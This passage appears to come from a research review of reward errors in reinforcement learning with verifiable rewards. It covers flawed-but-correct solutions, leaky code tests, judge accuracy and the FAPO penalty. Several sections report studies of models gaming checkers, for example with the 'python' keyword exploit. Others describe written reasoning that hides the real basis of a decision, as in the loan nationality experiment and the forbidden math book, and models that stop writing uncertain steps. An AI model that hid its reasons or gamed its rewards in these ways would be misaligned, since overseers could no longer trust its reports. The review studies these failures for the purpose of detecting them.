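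The test does not show that the internal score contains information beyond the text, because the controls don't include the text. Two correct solutions of equal length can differ in coherence, repetition and the validity of their steps. GLM-5.1 could assess all of these by reading, so a text-based reward model might explain the same variation. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of comparison an insufficiency test, because a positive result shows only that the baseline was insufficient. In one of their examples, tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about whether they were hateful or offensive, and offensive words alone provided 0.563 bits. If the baseline left out those words, any score that detected them could produce a large positive result.

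The choice of ratings creates a further limit, because GLM-5.1 produced them without access to internal states. It ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its output, so its ratings depended almost entirely on the text and the answer key. Even if an internal state had revealed a flaw absent from the text, that flaw could not have affected the rating.

A test of the weaker, usable-information claim would add the score of a text-based reward model to the controls, preferably one trained on the same rollouts. This would follow the method of Hewitt and colleagues, who compare a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on the baseline and the representation together. Using context-free word embeddings as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. The reward model test could be repeated with text-based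 models of increasing size. If the internal score added less as the text-based model grew, that would suggest that its advantage came from making information in the text easier to use.

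## How often does flawed reasoning earn full reward, and how is it detected?

In mathematics, a sizeable minority of solutions that earn full reward contain flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge rollouts with correct answers, and it flagged unreliable reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of them. The true share is uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. A judge that reads one solution at a time can also miss a cause of the answer that the solution doesn't mention. To find such causes, researchers change the input and check whether the answer changes.

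### Flawed positives during training

Ding and colleagues count a rollout with a correct answer as a flawed positive if any step is invalid, even one that the answer hardly depends on.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B generated solutions to DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the solutions. The figure of 20 to 40 per cent applies to the three models before any further training.

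Ding and colleagues also grouped questions by how often a model answered them correctly. Flawed positives were most common on questions the model usually got wrong and much rarer on those it usually got right. They treat the first group as early training and the second as late training, and conclude that flaws fade as a model learns. But this compares hard questions with easy ones rather than different stages of training. When they tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training, the share of flawed positives stayed near 30 per cent while accuracy rose. Both results could hold if the model's reasoning improved on easier questions while it began to get harder ones right by flawed methods.

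In a further trial, Qwen3-32B checked rollouts during training, and flawed positives received the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first than with an ordinary outcome reward, but ended clearly higher. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives help early in training but hinder it later.

The GRPO formula suggests why. Suppose that, early in training, only one of eight rollouts for Alice's question reaches the correct answer, 55, and it is the flawed solution described earlier. With an outcome reward, its advantage is 2.65, so training strongly reinforces everything in it, including both the mistaken subtraction and the correct observation that 2^(a−1) sets of smaller integers can accompany a. If the flawed solution received −1 instead, all eight rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. Later, when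 some rollouts are sound, the same penalty separates them from the flawed ones. The FAPO training method therefore uses a milder penalty.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the share of reasoning judged flawed, because accuracy depends on the answer key, not the judge's opinion. However, the gain comes from a preliminary trial on a test of only 30 questions.

### What counts as a flaw?

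The definition leaves room for disagreement about what makes a step invalid. One flawed positive that Ding and colleagues print is Qwen3-1.7B's solution to a problem about finding a + b + c for distinct numbers a, b and c. The equations x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x² + bx + c = 0 share a real root, and so do x² + x + a = 0 and x² + cx + b = 0. The solution uses the fact that the two shared roots are reciprocals, then assumes that both equal 1 because this simplifies the algebra. It arrives at the correct answer, −3.

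The human analysis calls the assumption unwarranted, but it is true and takes only a few lines to prove.

1. Call the first shared root α, so the second is 1/α.
2. The two roots of x² + ax + 1 = 0 multiply to 1, so 1/α is also a root of that equation.
3. Since 1/α solves both x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x² + x + a = 0, subtracting one from the other gives (a − 1)(1/α − 1) = 0.
4. If a were 1, the equation x² + x + 1 = 0 would need a real root, and it has none. So α = 1.

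The solution therefore skipped a step but asserted nothing false. Ding and colleagues also omit the model's preceding thinking, which might contain the missing argument. A strict judge would call the solution flawed, but a lenient one might not.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses a finer scale. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, independently graded 239 rollouts with correct answers to AIME problems. The possible grades were rigorous, mostly rigorous with flaws that the answer did not depend on, wrong in a way that the answer did depend on, and unsure. Ding and colleagues' definition would count both the second and third grades as flawed positives, although the third is a much more serious failure.

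The two judges agreed on 228 of the 239 rollouts (95 per cent). This is some evidence that the scale is reliable, but judges can agree and both be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### How accurate are the judges?

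To compare judges, Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from solutions in an existing benchmark, ProcessBench. All the solutions have correct answers, but some contain flawed reasoning. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed. Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. F1 combines the two as 2/(1/precision + 1/recall), so it is low if either is low.

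| Judge | Type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 76.6 | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 74.3 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Language model as judge | 69.4 | 97.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Language model as judge | 85.1 | 90.8 | 87.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed almost no flawed solutions, but nearly a third of the solutions it flagged were sound. About a quarter of the solutions flagged by the two process reward models were also sound, and the larger model was slightly less precise than the smaller. Ding and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that such models often flag trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

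The way step scores combine probably contributes. A solution counts as flawed if any step does, so small error rates accumulate. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 18 per cent of sound ten-step solutions.

Qwen3-32B, which produced the 20 to 40 per cent figure, had the highest F1 of these four. Multiplying the figure by precision and dividing by recall would lower it to between 19 and 37 per cent, but this correction is unreliable because precision depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. If FlawedPositiveBench had 500 flawed and 500 sound solutions, Qwen3-32B would catch 454 of the flawed ones and wrongly flag about 80 of the sound ones, or 16 per cent. If it flagged sound solutions at the same rate elsewhere, a measured share of 20 per cent would correspond to a true share of only 5 per cent,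 and a measured 40 per cent to a true 32 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the benchmark were flawed, the same precision and recall would imply true shares of 16 and 40 per cent. The low end of the range is therefore much less certain than the high end.

A small human check gives some support to the judge. Human readers examined 20 correct solutions from each of three tests, all produced by Qwen2.5-32B after training with an ordinary outcome reward.

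| Test | Flawed share according to Qwen3-32B | Flawed solutions found by human readers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 10 of 20 |

Across the three tests, the human readers found flaws in 25 per cent of solutions, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, found them in 24 per cent on average. This suggests that the judge doesn't greatly overcount flawed solutions, at least for this model. But 4 flawed solutions out of 20 are compatible with a true share from about 6 to 44 per cent, and the judge and the readers may have flagged different solutions despite their similar totals.

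The share of flawed positives is higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because its questions offer four options and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The share therefore depends on the question format as well as the model.

The flat 30 per cent during training should also be read with caution, because a judge's accuracy can change as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers and rejected 68 per cent of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. If Qwen3-32B also missed more flaws as Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, the true share late in training would have been higher than 30 per cent.

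### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Code offers a partial check on these estimates, because researchers can run a program on more tests instead of asking a judge. A false positive in code is a program that passes the tests used for the reward but fails more thorough ones, so it differs somewhat from a flawed positive in mathematics, which has a correct answer.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 simple Python tasks from the public MBPP collection. In the "leaky" arm, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the "hardened" arm, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The arms were otherwise the same, and Zhang ran each one five times for 400 steps.

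The figures in Zhang's paper indicate that about 15 per cent of rewarded rollouts in the leaky arm were false positives. Zhang reports 8.82 per cent, but this appears to be the share of all rollouts. In that arm, 49.97 per cent of rollouts passed both sets of tests, and adding 8.82 gives 58.79 per cent that earned a reward. That is 8.37 points more than the 50.42 per cent rewarded in the hardened arm, which is exactly the gap in reward that Zhang reports. Dividing 8.82 by 58.79 gives about 15 per cent, which also matches the paper's figures for separate quarters of training.

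Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives under written rules that a human approved, and confirmed 1,342 of them (47.57 per cent) as wrong code. Confirmed wrong programs therefore made up about 7 per cent of rewarded rollouts. Most of the other false positives involved faults in the extra tests, such as rejecting correct programs or supplying inputs that the task did not allow. The 95 per cent interval for the share of false positives confirmed as wrong is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. For two other small models, this share was 45.37 and 62.78 per cent.

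The confirmed share started at 68.84 per cent under the first version of the rules and fell as the audit found more faulty tests. Counting every disagreement between the lenient and strict checks as an error therefore overstated the number of real errors by about a factor of two. A mathematics judge that marks unsimplified fractions as errors could similarly inflate a count of flawed positives.

The leaky tests raised the reward by 8.37 points but did little measurable harm. On tasks outside the training set, the hardened arm's pass rate was only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang's upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false positives stayed flat. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have kept rewarding those mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

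This result differs from the clear gain that Ding and colleagues saw when they penalised flawed positives, but the two don't contradict each other because the models, tasks and errors were different. It also matters whether a model can learn to produce an error on demand. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of truly correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. The MBPP errors are specific to individual tasks, so a model can't learn a similar trick that works across them.

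Zhang also tested whether language models could spot the false positives by reading code without running it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated the small model's confirmed wrong programs from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.894, but managed only 0.617 on programs it had written itself. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 0.786 and 0.639. The two models did about as badly on each other's programs as on their own, so these programs seem to be harder to judge, rather than the models being lenient towards their own work. The comparison covered only two models, and the sets of programs differed in more than which model wrote them. Still, judges that perform well on a small model's mistakes may miss many of a stronger model's.

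### Why training records cannot settle the question

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee finding flawed rollouts from the training record alone, such as from patterns in the rewards or weight updates. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of tests supplies the reward.

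Let R(x, y) be 1 if the check accepts response y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise. Moya and colleagues assume that the check stays fixed and never rejects a correct response, so c can't exceed R. Any labelling of responses that meets this condition is compatible with the check. Their result covers any fixed standard of correctness, so c can be defined to be 1 only when a response has a right answer and no invalid step.

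The answer check accepts five of the eight rollouts in the earlier group for Alice's question. The reasoning in each of the five could be sound or flawed, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label them. Because training uses R but not c, all 32 labellings lead to the same rewards, advantages and weight updates.

No monitor can therefore tell from the record whether any accepted rollout is flawed, because it would raise the alarm just as often if none were. Even if some are known to be flawed, a monitor can't reliably identify which. For any accepted rollout, two compatible labellings produce the same record but disagree about that rollout. Any prediction is wrong under one of them, so the monitor's error rate is at least one half under at least one labelling.

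No update based on the record is guaranteed to make flawed rollouts less likely without also making sound ones less likely. Swapping the labels "sound" and "flawed" leaves the record unchanged, so an update that suppressed the flawed rollouts before the swap would suppress the sound ones after it.

A reader can still find flaws in saved rollouts despite these results. The record includes the text of every response, but the proof treats every labelling compatible with the record as possible, even one in which the mistaken subtraction in the solution to Alice's question is valid. A judge that knows some mathematics can rule that labelling out because it has knowledge that the answer check did not supply. Moya and colleagues get such knowledge from audits, which reveal the true labels of particular accepted responses and so rule out every labelling that disagrees. Drawing conclusions about other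 responses also requires assuming that similar responses tend to have similar labels.

The same limit applies to internal reward models. Moya and colleagues include the model's weights and anything computed from them, such as hidden states and attention maps, in the record. An internal reward model trained only on the answer check therefore isn't guaranteed to separate sound rollouts from flawed positives. It might still do so in practice, for example if the model's internal states for flawed positives resemble those for wrong answers. Testing this would require labels from another source, such as human readers.

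### Reasons that the text leaves out

An audit of individual steps assumes that the written steps led to the answer. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes an experiment in which the written reasoning mostly concealed the real reason for the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to decide on loan applications. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The "correct" decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote its reasoning first and then its decision. GRPO training rewarded the right decision and the required format, but not the content of the reasoning.

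The model learned the rule within about 150 steps. On 2,000 new applications, about 99.5 per cent of its decisions followed nationality, yet nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of responses, compared with 42.8 per cent before training. They were usually only in a summary of the application.

The stated reasons changed to suit the decision. One pair of applications described a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, and differed only in his nationality. The model treated the deficit as a minor concern and recommended approval when he was Canadian, but treated it as a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection when he was American. Either response might seem reasonable if read alone.

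To test whether the written reasoning affected the decision, the researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in each application, and had the model decide again with the original reasoning in place. About 85 per cent of the decisions stayed the same, compared with 75 per cent when the model could add to the reasoning before deciding. The decisions therefore depended largely on the written reasoning, but nationality had shaped that reasoning without being given as a reason.

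This is close to strict aliasing between different weights. Before training, the model might have rejected an American because of his deficit. After training, it could write the same rejection, word for word, because of his nationality. The experiment did not test for identical rejections, but it shows that a model's real basis for a decision can change while each explanation remains plausible.

The researchers also trained the model on rules based on other attributes, and it learned nearly all of them. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response used the relevant attribute to justify its decision. For most attributes, the responses seldom did. Training made such justifications somewhat more common if they had tended to accompany correct decisions beforehand, and less common if they had tended to accompany wrong ones. An outcome reward therefore reinforces whatever wording accompanies the right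 answer, whether or not it describes what caused the decision.

Even when the reasoning mentioned the relevant attribute, it could mislead. One rule approved applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. The reasoning described a surplus of $90 as leaving little room for more debt, but a deficit of $940 as insignificant. GPT-4o-mini accurately counted each of these responses as using net income, but only comparing them showed that the standard was backwards.

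The experiment used only one model and simple rules, and more complex strategies may need written steps. Chat models may also be reluctant to cite nationality or gender. According to the write-up, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to exploit coding environments usually described the exploit in their reasoning. It also cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that written explanations can systematically misrepresent the reason for an answer, and Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that newer reasoning models state the real reason more often but still far from always.

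### Reading the steps and changing the input

Reading the steps can show where a visible argument fails, as it does in the solution to Alice's question. This check works on a single rollout and doesn't require guessing what caused the mistake. Its accuracy depends on the reader, and it can't establish that the written argument produced the answer.

Changing the input can expose a method that was right by luck, even if nobody reads the steps. Suppose Bob's list has 1,000 sets instead of 2,024. A sound solution writes 1,000 as 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10} and the answer is 44. The flawed solution chose the largest n for which the first n positive integers gave too few sets. Here n would be 9, so it would answer 45. An answer check would then reject the flawed solution, although it would not locate the mistake.

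A similar problem arises when a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Gupta and Joshi report that some trained models instead list the label of each example, which the checker accepts, and that one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks. Unlike a correct rule, such a list fails on new examples.

Researchers can find an unstated reason by changing a feature that should not matter, such as nationality, and keeping the rest of the input fixed. If the decision changes, nationality affected it, regardless of the stated reasoning. This test needs at least two runs and does not show how the feature affected the decision. The loan researchers knew to swap nationality because they had built the rule themselves, but in ordinary training nobody would know in advance which features to test.

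## How far can reward models get without looking inside the model?

Reward models that read only text can find most of the flaws that checking the final answer misses, and training on their judgments improves a model's answers. The best-documented remedy is FAPO, in which a small judge model reads every solution with a correct answer and lowers the solution's reward if a step is invalid. FAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on six tests by 1.8 to 6.6 points. But rewarding text that looks good can also encourage a model to skip steps or conceal what influenced it. Rerunning the model on a changed prompt can expose some of these concealed influences without access to the model's internal states.

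### Training a small judge to find the first error

Qwen3-32B, the judge used for the earlier counts of flawed positives, is too slow to check every rollout during training, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller judge, FAPO-GenRM-4B, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This judge receives the problem, the correct answer and the solution split into numbered paragraphs. It reasons in writing, then outputs the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if it finds none.

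Ding and colleagues collected training data by having Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters solve the DAPO-Math problems. They kept the solutions with correct answers and had Qwen3-32B locate the first error in each solution three times. They discarded any solution on which the three attempts disagreed.

The judge's own reward is +1 for correctly classifying a solution as flawed or sound, and −1 otherwise. When the judge correctly flags a flawed solution, the reward falls by the distance between the predicted and true positions of the first error, divided by the number of paragraphs. For example, if the first error in a ten-paragraph solution is in the fourth paragraph, a judge that points to the fourth paragraph earns 1, one that points to the sixth earns 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and one that finds no error earns −1. A correct classification always earns more than an incorrect one,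 so training first improves the verdicts and then the locations.

The distance penalty deals with aliasing in the judge's own training. If the judge were rewarded only for its verdict, guessing "flawed" would get the same reward as finding the mistake.

On FlawedPositiveBench, training raised the judge's precision from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent, while recall fell from 97.9 to 91.4 per cent. Its F1 was 89.4 per cent, slightly above the 87.8 per cent of Qwen3-32B, which supplied its training labels. Discarding inconsistent labels may explain why the trained judge did better. It also beat Qwen3-32B on ProcessBench, but the two benchmarks overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. In a more useful test, Ding and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as judge, and the resulting model did worse.

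### How the penalty works within a group

FAPO subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any correct rollout that the judge flags. The default is λ = 1, so a sound rollout earns +1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table gives the resulting advantages for the earlier group of eight rollouts and three other groups, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Group of eight | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
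|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier group: 3 sound, 2 flawed, 3 wrong | 1.155 | 0 | −1.155 |
| Early in training: 2 flawed, 6 wrong | none | 1.732 | −0.577 |
| Late in training: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | 0.707 | −0.707 | −2.121 |
| All answers correct: 6 sound, 2 flawed | 0.577 | −1.732 | none |

With λ = 1, training reinforces flawed positives while wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones, and discourages flawed positives once the reverse is true. Ding and colleagues intended this shift because they found that flawed positives help training early on but hinder it later.

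In the early group, the penalty doesn't change the advantages. An ordinary outcome reward would also give 1.732 and −0.577, because halving the gap between the two rewards also halves the standard deviation.

When every answer is correct, an outcome reward gives no training signal, but FAPO still favours sound rollouts over flawed ones. This also means that a single mistake by the judge can have a large effect. If all eight rollouts were sound and the judge wrongly flagged one, that rollout would get an advantage of −2.646 and the other seven would each get 0.378. Such mistakes matter most on questions the model reliably solves, where flawed solutions are rare and a larger share of flags will be false.

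Ding and colleagues also claim that FAPO steadies training by shrinking the advantages of correct rollouts once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one. The late group is a counterexample, because FAPO increases the advantages of its sound rollouts. An outcome reward would give each of the seven correct rollouts an advantage of 0.378, whereas FAPO gives 0.707 to the sound ones and −0.707 to the flawed ones. The standard deviation rises, as their formula predicts, but only from 0.661 to 0.707, while the mean reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. FAPO's learning curves were smoother than the baseline's, but this argument doesn't explain why.

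The choice of λ = 1 is also open to question. A flawed positive's advantage turns negative when the ratio of sound to wrong rollouts exceeds 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues chose λ = 1 so that this happens once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, but when they varied λ for a 7B model, harsher penalties worked better.

| Ratio of sound to wrong at which the advantage turns negative | λ | Reward of a flawed positive | Performance |
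|---|---|---|---|
| Never (outcome reward) | 0 | 1 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 1 | 0 | 36.8 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 39.6 |

The λ values here are calculated from the formula because the 1/3 and −1/3 that the paper lists as λ for two of the settings appear to be the rewards for a flawed positive, 1 − λ. The harshest penalty tested did best, so the optimum may be closer to treating flawed positives as wrong.

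If all eight answers are wrong, FAPO can't help, because it penalises only correct ones. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, using tasks such as working out a dish's price from a chain of comparisons, or answering "Unknown" if a link is missing. Three small models scored almost zero on answerable questions that needed more than six steps. Their method, ANCHOR, inserts a known correct derivation into each group. If the other seven rollouts are wrong, the inserted one has an advantage of 2.646. They report that this stabilised training and improved accuracy where ordinary GRPO performed poorly, but it requires a correct derivation for every question.

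### What FAPO achieved

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, once with an ordinary outcome reward and once with FAPO. Each cell in the table gives the outcome-reward result first and the FAPO result second.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Flawed share of correct solutions, according to Qwen3-32B (%) | Flawed solutions found by human readers, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 | 4 → 2 |
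| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 | 1 → 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 | 10 → 7 |

Each AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of 3.5 or 4 points amounts to about one more correct answer. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than their size, because FAPO also did better on two other mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6 to 33.6 per cent, although the training problems were all mathematical.

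The fall in flawed reasoning is harder to assess because Qwen3-32B both labelled the judge's training data and produced the percentages in the table. The trained model may partly have learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. Human readers, who provide a more independent check, found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions after ordinary training and 9 of 60 after FAPO. That is also a fall, but it could easily be chance. The judge's figure barely fell on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test.

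The judge adds less than 20 per cent to the training time. It generates about 3,000 tokens for each verdict, nearly three times the length of the 7B model's solutions. Judging adds proportionally less time for models that reason at greater length, because the judge's output hardly grows. With Qwen3-4B, whose solutions average 12,000 tokens, judging took 10 per cent of the total time.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

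A judge can also reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning, and a reward for the verdict alone won't discourage this. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two advertisements for a game called Tips, each limited to 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second advertisement, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the experts, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the second advertisement's emoji and labels.

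Wang and colleagues trained judges on human preferences between pairs of responses, for which the annotators had also written down their reasons. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points. During training, another language model matched each point to at most one of the judge's reasons. The judge's reward was the product of two scores:

reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the same response as the humans and 0 otherwise, so a judge that gives good reasons for the wrong verdict still scores 0. The reason score is average precision, which is higher when the judge lists more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. Each position in the judge's list that matches a human reason contributes the share of reasons up to and including that position that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

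Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. Its reason score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.417. If the second and third matched instead, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.292.

The extra signal improved the verdicts as well as the reasons. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that differed only in their reward.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
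|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench (%) | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Creative-writing score of a model trained with the judge (%) | 62.0 | 69.1 |

Training with an outcome reward, based on verdicts alone, made the judge's reasons worse. Before training, they covered about 25 per cent of the human reasons. Coverage fell to 21 per cent with the verdict-only reward and rose to 37 per cent with the combined reward. With the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Yet accuracy during training was almost the same under both rewards.

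Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The combined reward depends on human explanations, which are expensive, and it gives no credit for valid reasons that the annotators overlooked. Wang and colleagues trained judges to compare pairs of responses, so their results don't show how well the method would detect flawed steps in mathematics.

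### Proofs that a program can check

A program that checks formal proofs can replace the judge's opinion with a definite answer. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to questions about whether a statement follows from a set of premises. A language model translated the premises and the statement into Lean 4, a programming language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The model in training then had to answer True if the statement follows, False if its negation follows, or Unknown if neither does.

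Each response argues for and against the three answers in separate sections, with room for a formal proof in the True and False sections. The reward for the final answer and the format applies to every token, as in ordinary GRPO. The tokens in each section also receive an advantage of their own, which depends on three things:

- whether the section correctly accepts or rejects its answer
- whether Lean accepts its proof (True and False sections only)
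- whether its conclusion agrees with the proof and the final answer

Suppose a model correctly answers True, but its proof fails. An outcome reward would give this response the same score as one with a valid proof. VeriLogic gives the response's True section credit for the right conclusion but none for the proof or for consistency.

With Qwen3-8B, the full system averaged 96.53 per cent accuracy on six logic tests, compared with 92.70 per cent for GRPO. A breakdown by component shows that most of this advantage came from other parts of the system.

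| Configuration | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, original questions | 80.70 |
| Untrained model, questions translated into Lean | 90.00 |
| GRPO with random rewards, translated questions | 91.94 |
| GRPO with rewards for the answer and format | 92.70 |
| Separate rewards for each section added | 93.67 |
| Repairs to failed proofs during testing also added | 96.53 |

The translation alone added 9.3 points, while the section rewards added 0.97. Random rewards added 1.94 points over the untrained model, so the correct answers contributed only 0.76 points to GRPO's result. Letting the model revise failed proofs up to three times with Lean's error messages added the last 2.86 points.

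Where the section rewards were applied mattered more than their small contribution suggests. Accuracy fell to 90.76 per cent, below ordinary GRPO, when Chen and colleagues applied each section's advantage to the whole response, and to 72.75 per cent when they swapped the advantages of the True and False sections.

A proof accepted by Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal premises. The translation may misrepresent the original question, and Lean doesn't check the prose around the proof. A failed proof attempt doesn't rule out a valid proof, so Lean can't confirm an answer of Unknown. Chen and colleagues kept only questions whose translations Lean accepted, and required a valid proof for those with a True or False answer. Their results therefore don't show how the method would perform on questions that are hard to formalise.

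### Rerunning the model without the forbidden book

A reward model can't detect from a solution whether the model that wrote it copied the answer from a source it was told not to use. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* with multiple-choice algebra questions. Each prompt contained a "math book" of solved problems, including the question itself, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions.

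This instruction led a reward model with 27 billion parameters to favor responses that hid their use of the book. It gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted using the book, but still gave high scores to correct ones that didn't mention it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that answered the questions, already relied on the book before any further training. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered its accuracy by 18.1 points, while the share of responses that admitted using the book changed by only 1.6 points.

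Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the missing information in four steps.

1. They ran the model on the original prompt, then on a copy with the relevant solution replaced.
2. If the answer was correct with the solution and wrong without it, they took this as evidence that the solution had caused the answer.
3. In those cases, they added a sentence to the response admitting that it used the book, and the reward model scored the extended text.
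4. They sampled ten responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one.

An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model gave the correct answer only when the solution was available and did not admit using it. Before training, 27.6 per cent of explanations were unfaithful, judged by the majority of 16 samples. This rose to 39.0 per cent after training with the ordinary 27B reward model and to 34.3 per cent after training with the added admissions.

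The improvement was larger in a second task, where the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes. Unfaithful explanations rose from 12.7 to 26.0 per cent with the ordinary reward model, but only to 15.2 per cent with the admissions. Ferreira and colleagues also tried a second reward model and a version that added the admission whenever the two answers differed. Across both tasks, the admissions reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with the ordinary reward model.

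A changed answer does not prove that the model copied the solution. When the untrained model always chose its most probable next token, 24.4 per cent of its explanations counted as unfaithful, but removing the solutions lowered accuracy by only 18.1 points. At least 6.3 per cent of the answers must therefore have been wrong with the solution and correct without it. Changing the prompt evidently affects some answers for reasons other than copying, so the method may add an admission to a solution the model worked out for itself. The method also works only for influences that researchers already know to test, as in the loan experiment.

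### The risk of scoring reasoning text

One argument against scoring reasoning text at all is that it teaches a model to write whatever scores well, whether or not the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Ferreira and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to monitor written reasoning for reward hacking during training and observed that this may lead the trained model to fabricate its reasoning.

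Ding and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried a more detailed reward, based on the proportion of steps before the first detected error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, which reduced visible errors but left more of the reasoning unstated. Its accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, then stalled.

FAPO's single penalty per solution leaves fewer opportunities of this kind but does not remove the incentive. Its judge looks for the earliest error, so it may also flag a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Ding and colleagues found that FAPO's solutions became shorter during training, which they attribute to more direct reasoning that needs less correction. They may be right, but a model that had learned to hide its false starts would also write shorter solutions.

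### Which cases of aliasing these remedies address

| Remedy | Score too coarse | Reward model misses a flaw | Strict aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPO | Yes, by penalising flawed positives | Partly, through a better judge | No |
| Rewarding a judge's reasons | Yes, in the judge's own training | Probably, but not tested on flawed steps | No |
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes, by scoring each section | Yes for formal proofs, no for the prose | No |
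| Causal attribution | Partly, by exposing some answers that were copied | No | Partly, for known influences and different weights |

Lean would accept a memorised proof as readily as one the model had just worked out.

Causal attribution can go further because it uses the model's answer to a second prompt. Suppose an early checkpoint solves an algebra question itself, and a later one copies the same solution word for word from the forbidden book. Removing the book's solution from the prompt could reveal this difference. As explained earlier, no such difference exists between identical solutions that a single checkpoint gives to the same prompt.

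## Do hidden states identify correct solutions better than the text does?

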